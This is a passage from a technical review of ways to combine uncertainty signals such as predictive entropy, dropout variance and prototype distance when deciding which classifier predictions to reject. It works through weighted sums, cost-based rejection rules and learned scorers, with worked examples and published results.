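| Min-max, one outlier | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.19 |
| z-score, clean set | −1.0 | 0 | 44 |
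| z-score, one outlier | −0.16 | −0.03 | 5.6 |
| Percentile rank, clean set | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Percentile rank, one outlier | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

With min-max scaling, one bad image in a thousand makes D look close to normal. Without that image, D's scaled value is far above 1, but implementations often cap such values at 1, which gives D the same score as a case at 2.0. D's z-score is 44 without the outlier, which would outweigh the other signals. With the outlier, it falls to an eighth of that but is still extreme. A more robust version of the z-score divides by the median absolute deviation, the median of the absolute differences from the median, which one outlier hardly affects. *Aurora* (2025), a study of Android malware classifiers, reports that the detector CADE scales its distance to the nearest class mean this way.

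Ranks are the least affected by outliers, and they stay the same if someone squares the distance or takes its logarithm. Vadillo and colleagues also chose a quantile scale for the uncertainty in their prototype distances. But ranks discard size, so an input just beyond every reference case gets 1.00, and so does one ten times as far away. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. If most dropout variances lie between 0.0001 and 0.0005, ranking spreads them evenly from 0 to 1, even where they differ only because dropout switches off units at random.

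### The weighted sum

With percentile ranks $r_H$ for entropy, $r_V$ for dropout variance and $r_D$ for distance, the general weighted sum is

$$S(x)=w_H\,r_H(x)+w_V\,r_V(x)+w_D\,r_D(x),\qquad w_H+w_V+w_D=1.$$

We assume the four inputs have the ranks below in a larger, messier reference set, where one case in 100 has a greater prototype distance than D. A fifth of the reference cases have zero dropout variance, as do A, B and D, so these three get a variance rank of 0.10 when each tie counts as half. The distances of B and C both round to 1.2, but C's is slightly larger.

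| Input | Entropy | Variance | Distance | Equal-weight sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B, ambiguous | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| C, unstable | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| D, unfamiliar | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.99 |

A threshold of 0.6 on the sum flags only C. Each signal has a weight of one third and can add at most 0.33, so an input with one extreme rank is flagged only if its other two ranks average more than 0.4. C meets this condition partly because predictive entropy already includes the disagreement that dropout variance measures. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would flag B, C and D, but also an unremarkable input with a rank of 0.45 on every signal. That input's sum is higher than D's, so no threshold can flag D without also flagging that input. Equal weights therefore undermine the reason for combining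 the signals, which is to catch inputs like B and D, where one signal detects a problem that the others miss.

No published system seems to add up exactly these three signals. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) computes a very similar set for radar images of ships: one minus the top softmax probability, dropout variance averaged over classes, and the distance to the nearest class mean. It evaluates them as separate scores. *SECURE-AI* (2026), a cough detector, computes predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information from 20 dropout passes. It also computes the Mahalanobis distance to a single point, the mean of the coughs that the model correctly detected in validation. A slamming door that the model rightly labels "not a cough" may also lie far from this point. Part of the distance therefore reflects the class of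 the sound and not its novelty, and any formula that adds it to the other signals would need to account for that.

*NeuroFAIR curator* uses a fixed weighted sum of seven other signals to rank brain-tumour scans for human checking. Each signal is between 0 and 1, and the weights range from 0.10 to 0.18. Classification uncertainty has a weight of 0.18, and the other signals include missing metadata and poor image quality. A scan that scores 0.2 on all seven signals therefore ranks above one that scores 1 on classification uncertainty and 0 on everything else. That order may suit a curator looking for generally poor records, but it would suit a system that must catch wrong diagnoses much less well.

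Adding a weak signal can also make the score worse. *AURA* (2026), which classifies images of bacteria exposed to drugs, tested several confidence signals for finding errors. Entropy over the candidate answers had an AUROC of 0.821, while a signal that used only the context and ignored the image had 0.55, little better than chance. The full composite did worse than entropy alone. The paper explains that noisy signals add variance without consistently improving discrimination. Averaging reduces independent noise, but it improves the score only when each signal carries enough information about errors to justify its weight.

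### The maximum

To flag an input when any one signal is high, a designer can take the maximum of the ranks instead of the sum. A threshold of 0.9 then flags B, C and D and releases A.

Flagging an answer when any one of the three signals exceeds its threshold causes more false alarms, meaning flags on correct answers. Suppose each signal alone would flag 5% of correct answers, and the three are independent. A correct answer passes all three checks with probability $0.95^3=0.857$, so 14.3% of correct answers get a flag. With a threshold of 0.9 on each rank, and reference cases that are all correct answers, each check flags 10% of them and the three together flag 27.1%. To bring the total back to 5%, each rank needs a threshold of $0.95^{1/3}=0.983$. C and D still exceed it, but B, at 0.95, no longer does.

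The signals are not independent. In a graph neural network applied to protein interactions, *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (2026) found rank correlations between entropy and dropout variance of 0.49 to 0.67, rising with the depth of the network. Three checks that each have a 5% false-alarm rate can together produce anything from 5% false alarms, if they always flag the same cases, to 15%, if no two ever flag the same case. Overlap therefore reduces the false alarms from taking the maximum, but it also limits how many additional errors the extra signals can catch. A designer can compute the maximum for every correct reference case and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those maxima, which gives 5% false alarms on that set whatever the correlations.

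A power mean is a compromise between the sum and the maximum. It raises each rank to a power, averages the results and takes the matching root. With a power of 4, the scores of A to D are 0.16, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.75, so a threshold of 0.6 flags B, C and D. The input with three ranks of 0.45 still scores 0.45 and is not flagged. The designer must also justify the choice of power.

### Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification

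Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification (HUQ), the method of Vazhentsev and colleagues, changes its formula according to where the input lies. It combines two kinds of signal and leaves out dropout variance. The epistemic signal $U_E$ is a distance or density in feature space, such as the Mahalanobis distance. The aleatoric signal $U_A$ is either entropy or one minus the top softmax probability, and the two gave very similar results. HUQ computes its score in three steps:

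1. If $U_E$ is at or below a threshold $\delta_{\min}$, the input counts as in-distribution.
2. If an in-distribution input has $U_A$ above a second threshold, $\delta_{\max}$, it also counts as ambiguous.
3. The score is a rank or a mixture of ranks, where $R(u,\mathcal D)$ is the position of $u$ in the sorted values of a dataset $\mathcal D$, and $\mathcal D_{\text{in}}$ contains only the in-distribution cases:

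$$U_{\text{HUQ}}(x)=\begin{cases}R(U_A,\mathcal D_{\text{in}}) & \text{in-distribution, not ambiguous}\\ R(U_A,\mathcal D) & \text{in-distribution, ambiguous}\\ (1-\alpha)\,R(U_E,\mathcal D)+\alpha\,R(U_A,\mathcal D) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Clear in-distribution inputs get low scores because they are ranked in a shorter list, while ambiguous ones keep their full aleatoric rank. For out-of-distribution inputs, Vazhentsev and colleagues mix the aleatoric and distance ranks instead of relying on distance alone, because a network can often generalise to unfamiliar inputs, so its probabilities are still informative.

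With 1,000 reference cases, $\delta_{\min}$ at the 20th percentile of distance, $\delta_{\max}$ at the 90th percentile of entropy and $\alpha=0.5$, A scores at most 200 because it is in-distribution and clear. The last line of the formula applies to the other three. B scores 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 950 = 675, C scores 725 and D scores 595. D is again below B and C, for the same reason as in the weighted sum. With $\alpha=0.3$, distance has more weight and D scores highest, at 753, compared with 565 for B and 635 for C.

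HUQ switches formulas at a distance threshold, so an ambiguous input just beyond the threshold gets a lower uncertainty score than an equally ambiguous one just inside it. For example, an input with an entropy rank of 950 and a distance exactly at the 20th percentile counts as in-distribution and scores 950. If it moves slightly farther from the training data, the last line applies and, with $\alpha=0.5$, its score falls to about 575.

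The designer has to choose $\alpha$, $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$. Vazhentsev and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data and used a grid search to find the values that gave the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve. The form of the score is fixed, but its weights come from labelled examples, so HUQ is close to a learned combination. Vazhentsev and colleagues found $\alpha$ to be the most important setting. In their plots for the language model ELECTRA with the Mahalanobis distance, the chosen $\alpha$ ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across datasets, so no single weight would have suited every dataset. For three of the eight datasets, the chosen $\delta_{\min}$ was zero, which leaves almost no input in-distribution and reduces HUQ to a weighted sum of two ranks.

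They tested the method on five datasets of toxic language, one of news topics and two of graded reviews. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for ELECTRA, averaged over five training runs. Lower is better, and only values in the same row are comparable. The last column compares HUQ with the better of the two single signals.

| Dataset | One minus top probability | Mahalanobis distance | HUQ | Change |
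|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 | −4.7% |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 | −3.8% |
| Jigsaw | 112.1 | 101.0 | 95.1 | −5.9% |
| Twitter | 887.1 | 912.9 | 878.3 | −1.0% |
| ImplicitHate | 380.2 | 386.1 | 386.0 | +1.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 433.4 | 436.3 | 383.2 | −11.6% |
| SST-5 | 446.1 | 458.8 | 433.8 | −2.8% |
| Amazon | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 | +0.6% |

With ELECTRA, HUQ did best on six of the eight datasets, but its gain was larger than its standard deviation across training runs only on 20 Newsgroups and SST-5. This comparison may be too strict, because all three scores come from the same trained networks and could rise and fall together. With a second language model, BERT, HUQ also did best on six datasets, but two of those gains were below 0.3%.

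A stronger distance signal left less room for improvement. Robust density estimation fits a separate covariance to each class and limits the influence of outliers. When HUQ used it as the distance signal with ELECTRA, the combination beat both of its components on only four datasets. On Twitter, the top probability alone scored 887 (lower is better), the density signal alone 1,066 and the combination 905. The combination avoided most of the density signal's error but still did slightly worse than the top probability alone.

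Vazhentsev and colleagues investigated why HUQ sometimes fails to help. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier to tell training texts from test texts by their features. The better the classifier did, the smaller HUQ's gain tended to be (rank correlation −0.8). For a variant of HUQ that uses a different density signal, DDU, the gain was 11% on ToxiGen, where the classifier could not tell the two sets apart. The gain was 1.8% on Jigsaw, 0.3% on Amazon and 0.02% on ImplicitHate, where the two sets were easiest to tell apart.

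They suggest that errors under such a shift come mainly from unfamiliar texts, which the density signal handles well by itself. Their ELECTRA results do not fit this explanation. DDU alone was worse than the top probability on all three of those datasets, by 171 to 112 on Jigsaw and 4,711 to 3,529 on Amazon. More likely, the density signal ranked the errors there badly and so added little. This is a problem for the first view, because a distance or density signal should be most useful on shifted data.

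HUQ adds less than 5% to the time of an ordinary prediction, compared with 400% for an ensemble of separately trained networks, and it beat that ensemble on three datasets. Mixing the signals can also reduce false alarms. Vazhentsev and colleagues show four correctly classified ParaDetox texts for which one signal was high and the other low. HUQ gave them moderately low scores, whereas taking the maximum of the two signals would have flagged all four. When both signals were wrongly high, HUQ's score was also wrongly high.

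Ranks depend on the choice of $\mathcal D$, which the paper calls only "some dataset". *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) describes HUQ as ranking each test case within the dataset, which makes an input's score depend on the other inputs in the same batch. If D arrives in a batch of 100 equally unfamiliar images, its distance rank is about the middle of the batch and no longer shows that D is unfamiliar. A working system therefore needs a stored reference set, preferably of examples held out from training, since a network usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones. A later version, HUQ-2, appears in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025).

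### Confidence divided by dropout spread

A ratio can combine signals without a reference set if both have the same units. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) normalises dropout variance by the highest class probability, because variance alone ignores how close an input is to a class boundary. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning*, use a similar ratio the other way up, so that higher values mean more trust. Their system grades breast-cancer tissue for HER2, a protein that helps to determine treatment, as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. The score is

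$$F=\frac{\text{confidence with dropout off}}{\text{standard deviation of the confidence over 256 dropout passes}}.$$

The system rejects a grade unless $F$ exceeds the threshold for that grade: 12.1 for 0, 16.2 for 1+, 11.6 for 2+ and 21.2 for 3+. A confidence of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives $F = 18$, which is enough for the first three grades but not for 3+. Shen and colleagues chose the thresholds on validation data to reject more than 30% of the errors while keeping as many correct grades as possible.

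On 412 new tissue samples, the system rejected 24 of 79 wrong grades (30.4%) and 24 of 333 correct ones (7.2%). Accuracy rose from 80.8% on all samples to 84.9% on those it kept. Half of the 48 rejections were needless, and 55 errors got through. A more lenient set of thresholds rejected 16 errors and 12 correct grades. The strict set thus rejected 20 more samples and caught 8 more errors, so under Chow's rule it is better if a rejection is less than 0.4 times as bad as an error. The strict set also rejected every 3+ sample that the system had graded 0, an error that could deny a patient treatment.

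The ratio depends heavily on the dropout settings. Shen and colleagues used a dropout rate of 70%. At lower rates, the method caught significantly fewer errors, and at rates of 95% or more it rejected many more correct grades. Using more than 256 passes helped little.

Division also gives halving the standard deviation the same effect as doubling the confidence. With four grades, the top probability can vary only from 0.25 to 1, but the standard deviation can shrink towards zero, so it tends to dominate the ratio. For C, the ratio is about 0.47/0.43, or 1.1, and any of the thresholds would reject it. B and D have no dropout variance, so their ratios are infinite and both pass, although B's prediction is nearly a coin toss. Accepting cases like B may matter for HER2. Three pathologists agreed exactly on only 75.9% of the test samples and on 68.9% of those graded 2+, so some of the remaining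 errors probably come from tissue that is ambiguous to people too. A network can be consistently unsure about such tissue.

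## Second view: learn the combination or derive it from costs

Supporters of the second view want the weights to come from outside the formula, because catching errors doesn't require equal weights, or a power of 4 instead of 3. A designer can fit a score to a record of right and wrong answers, or derive the best score mathematically from the cost of each kind of mistake.

### The cost-based rule

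Chow's rule weighs the cost of an error against the cost of a rejection, but it assumes every input is familiar. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) extends the rule to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The paper assigns no cost to rejecting an unfamiliar input and weights three other events: $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ for a wrong answer to a familiar input, $c_{\text{in}}$ for rejecting a familiar input, and $c_{\text{out}}$ for giving any answer to an unfamiliar one.

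For a single input $x$, let $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs at that point, and let $p_{\max}$ be the true probability of the most likely class if $x$ is familiar. Answering adds

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,(1-p_{\max})\,P_{\text{in}}(x)+c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(x)$$

to the expected loss, and rejecting adds $c_{\text{in}}P_{\text{in}}(x)$. Dividing both by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the best possible rule, which is to reject when

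$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,(1-p_{\max})+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}.$$

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the probability of error and a density ratio. When $c_{\text{out}}=0$, the rule reduces to Chow's. When $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1$, the error term vanishes and the rule only tests whether an input is unfamiliar.

Suppose $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are both 0.1, and the density ratio is 0.01 for inputs A (clear), B (ambiguous) and C (unstable) and 5 for D (unfamiliar). A scores 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.041, so the system answers it. B and C each score 0.417 and D scores 0.54, so the system rejects all three. D has the highest score, whereas the equal-weight sum of ranks put it below an unremarkable input. One extreme density ratio is enough for a rejection because the ratio has no upper limit, while a rank cannot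 exceed 1.

The rule also amounts to Chow's rule with a tolerance that shrinks as inputs become less familiar. With these weights, the system accepts an error probability of up to 0.125 when the ratio is 0 and up to 0.0625 when it is 0.5. It rejects every input when the ratio is 1 or more.

Narasimhan and colleagues use the rule to show how badly confidence alone can fail when a class is missing from the training data. Their example has two known classes and one unseen class. For an input with true class probabilities (0.48, 0.48, 0.04), a perfect classifier for the known classes gives each of them 0.5. For a second input with probabilities (0.09, 0.01, 0.90), it gives the first class 0.9, because it divides 0.09 by the 0.10 that the known classes share. The classifier is much more confident on the second input, even though that input has a 90% chance of belonging to the unseen class, so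 no confidence threshold can reject it and accept the first.

### Where distance and dropout variance fit

The rule calls for a density ratio, and prototype distance can stand in for it under certain conditions. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the classes are about equally common, and unfamiliar inputs spread evenly over the feature space. The nearest class then contributes most of $P_{\text{in}}$, and with $D$ as the Mahalanobis distance to its mean,

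$$\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}\approx k\,e^{D(x)^2/2}$$

for some constant $k$. If the system used only the distance, this would not matter, because the exponential preserves the order of the inputs. In a sum with the error probability, it matters a great deal. With $k=0.001$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0.1$, the second term of the rule is 0.009 at a distance of 3 and 0.30 at a distance of 4. Against a threshold of 0.1, it goes from negligible to decisive within one unit. The ideal sum therefore behaves much like the maximum of the first view, which flags an input when any one signal is high.

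These conditions are hard to meet. If the unfamiliar inputs are foxes whose features lie near the dog prototype, the true ratio is high even though the distance is short. The constant $k$ also depends on how unfamiliar inputs are distributed, which the designer seldom knows. Narasimhan and colleagues propose either replacing the ratio with any existing score for unfamiliar inputs, or learning both terms using a sample that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

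The rule does not use dropout variance. The expected cost of an answer depends on the probability that it is wrong, and averaging that probability over dropout passes gives $1-\bar p_k$ however much the passes differ. B and C have the same mean probabilities, so they have the same expected error, 0.52, and the same score, despite C's variance of 0.123.

Variance can still be useful when the other two quantities are poor estimates. If a network's averaged probabilities are too confident on inputs where the passes disagree, variance helps correct them. If disagreement tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs, variance can help estimate the density ratio. Whether either condition holds depends on the network, so a designer has to check both against data.

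### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, start from a similar mixture of inputs but design the score by hand. They found that many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are worse than the softmax at separating right from wrong answers to familiar inputs. One such detector, energy, which is computed directly from the logits, beat the top softmax probability at telling photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from the nature photographs of iNaturalist. But it did so only because it gave wrongly classified familiar images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones, which does not help a system that should reject both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs.

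Their method, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), leaves the softmax score almost unchanged for familiar inputs and raises the uncertainty as inputs become less familiar. They write it in terms of confidence. Turned into an uncertainty score, it is

$$U=(S_1^{\max}-S_1)\left(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\right),$$

where $S_1$ is the top softmax probability or the negative of the entropy, $S_1^{\max}$ is its largest possible value, and $S_2$ is a score that is lower for unfamiliar inputs. They set $a$ three standard deviations below the mean of $S_2$ on familiar data and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation, so the method needs no examples of errors or of unfamiliar inputs.

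Xia and Bouganis used the size of the feature vector, or the part of it outside the main directions of the training features, as $S_2$. Negative prototype distance could be used instead. If entropy is the first signal and prototype distance has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the score is the entropy multiplied by 1.05 at the mean distance, by 2 at 1.8 and by 21 at 2.4. B, at the mean distance, scores 0.90. An input with A's probabilities would score 0.24 at the mean distance but 4.9 at 2.4.

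A plain sum of $S_1$ and $S_2$ did less well in their comparison, because any weight large enough to catch unfamiliar images also made right and wrong answers harder to separate. The product $S_1S_2$ has a different problem, which is that adding a constant to $S_2$ changes the ranking of the cases. SIRC matched or beat the top softmax probability across a range of image datasets and convolutional networks.

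SIRC multiplies its terms, so an input whose top probability is exactly 1 gets a score of 0, whatever its distance. Rounding produces such probabilities in accurate networks, and ReLU networks approach them far from the training data. The cost-based rule would still reject a distant input of this kind because of its density ratio.

### Logistic regression on the signals

A designer with a record of right and wrong answers can fit the weights to it. The simplest method is logistic regression, which models the probability that an answer is wrong as

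$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\beta_0+\beta_H H+\beta_V V+\beta_D D.$$

Fitting finds the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. These outcomes, like the reference set for ranks, should come from examples not used to train the network.

Suppose the fit gives $\beta_0=-4.5$, $\beta_H=5$, $\beta_V=4$ and $\beta_D=0.3$. For A, $z=-4.5+1.15+0+0.3=-3.05$, which gives a 4.5% chance of error. The chance is 54% for B, 66% for C and 41% for D. These are probabilities, so if they are accurate, the system can compare them directly with Chow's rejection cost. At $c=0.1$, it answers A and rejects the others.

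Regression also avoids two problems with the fixed formulas. The signals don't have to share a scale, because each coefficient adjusts to its signal's units. Fitting the coefficients together corrects for double counting. If predictive entropy already contains most of the information about errors that dropout variance provides, $\beta_V$ will be small and can even be negative.

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) built an early detector of adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. They used logistic regression to combine dropout uncertainty with the density of training examples around the input in feature space. Attackers who knew about the detector later defeated it.

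### Learned scorers for medical scans and visual questions

*DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, AAAI 2026) replaces the regression with a small neural network. An ensemble of three or five separately trained networks classifies a medical scan. The small network takes the ensemble's highest averaged probability and the entropy of its averaged probabilities, and estimates the probability that the ensemble is wrong. It learns from held-out scans with known outcomes.

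They call the entropy "disagreement", but it mixes disagreement with ambiguity. B and C have the same averaged probabilities, so DEGRE would give them the same score. In a task with two classes, such as haemorrhage or no haemorrhage, the entropy depends only on the top probability, so it adds no information. The small network can then change the order of the cases only by assigning a higher risk to some confident answers than to less confident ones.

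Nguyen Hong and colleagues tested DEGRE on twelve sets of medical images and report that it cut the area under the risk-coverage curve by 68.2% on average, compared with the ensemble's own confidence. On the six sets for which they give detailed figures, the mean area with five networks fell from 0.0105 to 0.0027, and two sets of brain-haemorrhage scans account for 91% of the fall. On the smaller of these two, all the rejection rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 test scans. DEGRE rejected two of them, while using the ensemble's confidence led to five rejections, and two errors got through with each method.

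In the same experiments, dropout variance alone did worse than the ensemble's confidence on five of the six sets. A fixed heuristic for combining confidence with disagreement improved the area on the small haemorrhage set, from 0.0334 to 0.0282, but worsened it on COVID-19 scans, from 0.0058 to 0.0081. DEGRE, which learns the combination, did better than the heuristic on both sets, with areas of 0.0089 and 0.0020, though the comparison on 30 scans is weak evidence.

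Evidence from vision-language models rests on far more data. These models answer questions about images in several tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own probability. *HARMONY* (Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) uses a network with 113 million parameters, trained to predict whether an answer is correct. Its inputs are the text of the question and answer, the probability of each token, and the hidden states (the numbers inside the model as it processes the text).

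They removed inputs one at a time to see how much each contributed. The AUROC values for detecting wrong answers from the model LLaVA-13B on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require common sense, were as follows.

| Score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability (fixed formula) | 77.5 |
| Semantic entropy (fixed formula) | 80.8 |
| Learned, text only | 59.5 |
| Learned, text and probabilities | 80.2 |
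| Learned, text and hidden states | 80.7 |
| Learned, all three | 83.7 |

Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how widely their meanings vary, so it takes more computation than a single pass. Scorers that learned from text and only one of the other two signals did no better. The gain of about three points came from combining both signals, which is the benefit expected of a composite score. With the full scorer, the smaller LLaVA-7B could answer 61% of the questions at an error rate of 10%, compared with 51% for an earlier learned scorer that used token probabilities and 44% for one that used hidden states.

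The gain is small in some cases. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, it was 0.01 points for the model InstructBLIP. On questions about pathology images, HARMONY reached 97.3, compared with 82.4 for the best fixed formula. Both earlier learned scorers were already above 96, so almost all the improvement over the fixed formula came from learning and very little from adding a signal.

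### Ordering whole sets of signals

Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, learn a combination without any record of errors. Their method, VecUQ-OT, treats the signals for each input as the coordinates of a point. It must then rank two points by uncertainty even when one has higher entropy and the other has higher distance.

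One method combines the signals using optimal transport, which finds the lowest-cost way to move one set of points onto another. The method computes the signals for a set of familiar inputs, scales each signal separately, and moves the resulting points onto a regular cloud of target points, with squared distance as the cost. For a new input, it averages the targets, giving more weight to those closest to the input's signals. The uncertainty score is the distance from the origin to that average.

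An average of targets always lies within the cloud, so very unfamiliar inputs could end up near its middle. Kotelevskii and colleagues therefore add artificial points to the familiar data, with values up to five times each signal's maximum.

In a two-class example built to show the benefit, one minus the top probability had an AUROC of 0.766 for errors but 0.099 for unfamiliar inputs. The Mahalanobis distance had 0.445 and 1.000, and the combination had 0.710 and 1.000. On real images, combining three measures from an ensemble with the Mahalanobis distance gave an average AUROC of 0.874 for unfamiliar inputs, compared with 0.872 for the best single measure. For errors, the averages were 0.880 and 0.882. The combination matches the best single measure without the designer having to know which one that is, but adds almost no further improvement.

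The combination also worked when one signal was bad. On Tiny ImageNet, the distance had AUROCs of 0.44, 0.41 and 0.51 for three sets of unfamiliar images, worse than chance on two and barely better on the third, yet the combination stayed level with the best measure. This may be because the three ensemble measures outweighed the distance. When Kotelevskii and colleagues put all four signals on a common scale, the combination's AUROC on one of these sets fell from 0.83 to 0.42, close to the distance's own 0.41. The method uses no examples of errors, so it can't weight the signals by how reliable they are, and each signal's influence depends on the scaling.

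### Evidence from similar examples

Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks*, use class probabilities, dropout and closeness in feature space together. They judge each prediction by how the network behaves on similar images, with Dempster-Shafer theory as the means of combining the evidence. The theory lets a source commit part of its belief to particular classes and leave the rest as ignorance. The method has four steps:

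1. Run the image through the network many times with dropout on. The belief in each class is the 10th percentile of its probability over the passes, and whatever remains of the total of 1 is ignorance. The more the passes vary, the greater the ignorance.
2. Find the three most similar images in a separate reference set, and compute their beliefs in the same way.
3. Fuse the beliefs of the three images with Dempster's rule.
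4. Accept the prediction only if the image's own beliefs and the fused beliefs favour the same class, and both exceed a threshold.

Dempster's rule multiplies the beliefs of two sources, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest. Suppose one image gives fox 0.6, dog 0.1 and ignorance 0.3, and another gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The contradictory combinations add up to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.17. Support for fox is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63, and dividing by 1 − 0.17 = 0.83 gives 0.76. This increase from 0.6 and 0.5 is justified if the sources are independent, but here all the beliefs come from the same network and can share its mistakes.

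Gharoun and colleagues compared the method with a threshold on predictive entropy, using two pretrained image networks, BiT and ViT, and test sets of 9,000 images. The table shows how many wrong answers the system accepted and how many right answers it flagged.

| Data and network | Accepted errors, entropy | Accepted errors, fusion | Flagged right answers, entropy | Flagged right answers, fusion |
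|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BiT | 121 | 104 | 1,636 | 1,577 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 44 | 38 | 984 | 912 |
| CIFAR-100, BiT | 599 | 182 | 2,094 | 2,926 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 147 | 122 | 3,002 | 2,492 |

In three rows, fusion is better on both counts. For BiT on CIFAR-100, it accepts far fewer errors, but partly because its threshold is stricter, as it also flags 832 more right answers. A fairer comparison is with a stricter entropy threshold, which accepts 257 errors and flags 3,089 right answers, and there fusion is still better, but by much less.

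The method would probably accept D. It always retrieves the three nearest images, however far away they are, and does not use their distance in its decision. If D's nearest neighbours belong to the class the network predicts, it finds no disagreement. The method also ignores the true labels of the reference images. In one published example, the network mistook a lion for a fox, the image's three nearest neighbours were all foxes, and the system accepted the answer.

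### Few errors to learn from

An accurate classifier makes few errors for a combiner to learn from. A network that is right 99% of the time makes about 50 errors on 5,000 held-out examples. Mushtaq and colleagues found that HARMONY needed at least 2,000 labelled examples to match the length-normalised probability and about 6,000 to beat the earlier learned scorers. Their models were wrong fairly often, so a more accurate classifier could need many more examples to produce the same number of errors.

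Regression has fewer coefficients to estimate, but it can still get the sign of one wrong. Suppose the 5,000 held-out examples are all familiar, with prototype distances that have a standard deviation of 0.2. If distance is unrelated to the other signals, the standard error of its coefficient is roughly $1/(0.2\sqrt{50})$, or 0.7. A true coefficient of 0.3 would then be estimated as negative about one time in three. If the estimate were −0.3, the regression above would give A a 2.5% chance of error and D, the unfamiliar input, a 0.2% chance, the lowest of the four. This happens because the regression extends a trend estimated at distances between about 0.8 and 2.0 to a distance of 10.

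Adding unfamiliar inputs to the held-out set can lead the regression to make the coefficient positive, but only for the kinds of input the designer included. New kinds can behave differently, and Nguyen Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in the data can harm DEGRE. Mushtaq and colleagues tested HARMONY on mixtures with a growing share of questions from a dataset absent from its training. HARMONY's AUROC and that of the length-normalised probability, which involves no learning, both fell steadily, and HARMONY stayed ahead of the other scores. The shift was mild, since both datasets consist of general-knowledge questions about everyday photographs.

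The cost-based rule does not need a record of errors, but its weights depend on the costs of mistakes and on the share of inputs that will be unfamiliar. Xia and Bouganis point out that an operator is likely to know very little about that share. The rule does establish that the score should never fall as the density ratio rises, so a designer who accepts distance as a stand-in for that ratio can forbid a negative coefficient for distance in the regression. That prevents D from looking safer than A, but the designer still has to set the size of the coefficient from examples of unfamiliar inputs or by judgment.

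## Third view: keep the signals separate or use only one

The equal-weight sum of ranks gave B (ambiguous) a score of 0.48 and D (unfamiliar) a score of 0.43. Nobody could tell from these scores that the two inputs need different treatment. A second reader or a sharper scan may settle B, whereas D needs new training examples or a refusal. Some designers therefore keep the signals separate, so that each flag shows why the input is uncertain. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which studies clinical language models, similarly criticizes earlier work on abstention for not distinguishing between the possible next actions. Other designers use only one signal, because in many benchmarks more elaborate scores hardly improve the ranking of errors.

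### Choosing which images to label

The cause of uncertainty matters most clearly when someone chooses which new examples to label. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) filled a pool with 1,000 clear handwritten digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones that were made to look like more than one digit. They started with 20 labelled digits, repeatedly added the five most uncertain ones from the pool, and retrained the network each time.

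Labelling the digits with the highest softmax entropy gave a peak accuracy of about 50%, while labelling digits whose features lay in sparsely populated regions gave 70% with 240 labels. Entropy favours ambiguous digits, whose labels improve the network little. An ensemble also learned more when digits were chosen by mutual information than by predictive entropy. Predictive entropy is a sum that includes mutual information, so here the sum was less useful than mutual information alone.

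### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

The method behind this experiment, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), needs only one ordinary pass and no dropout. It has four steps:

1. Train a network with residual layers and spectral normalisation, to limit feature collapse.
2. Compute each class's share $\pi_k$ of the training set, and the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ of its features. The density at a new feature vector $z$ is $q(z)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$, where $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density.
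3. If the density is below a threshold, report the input as unfamiliar and stop.
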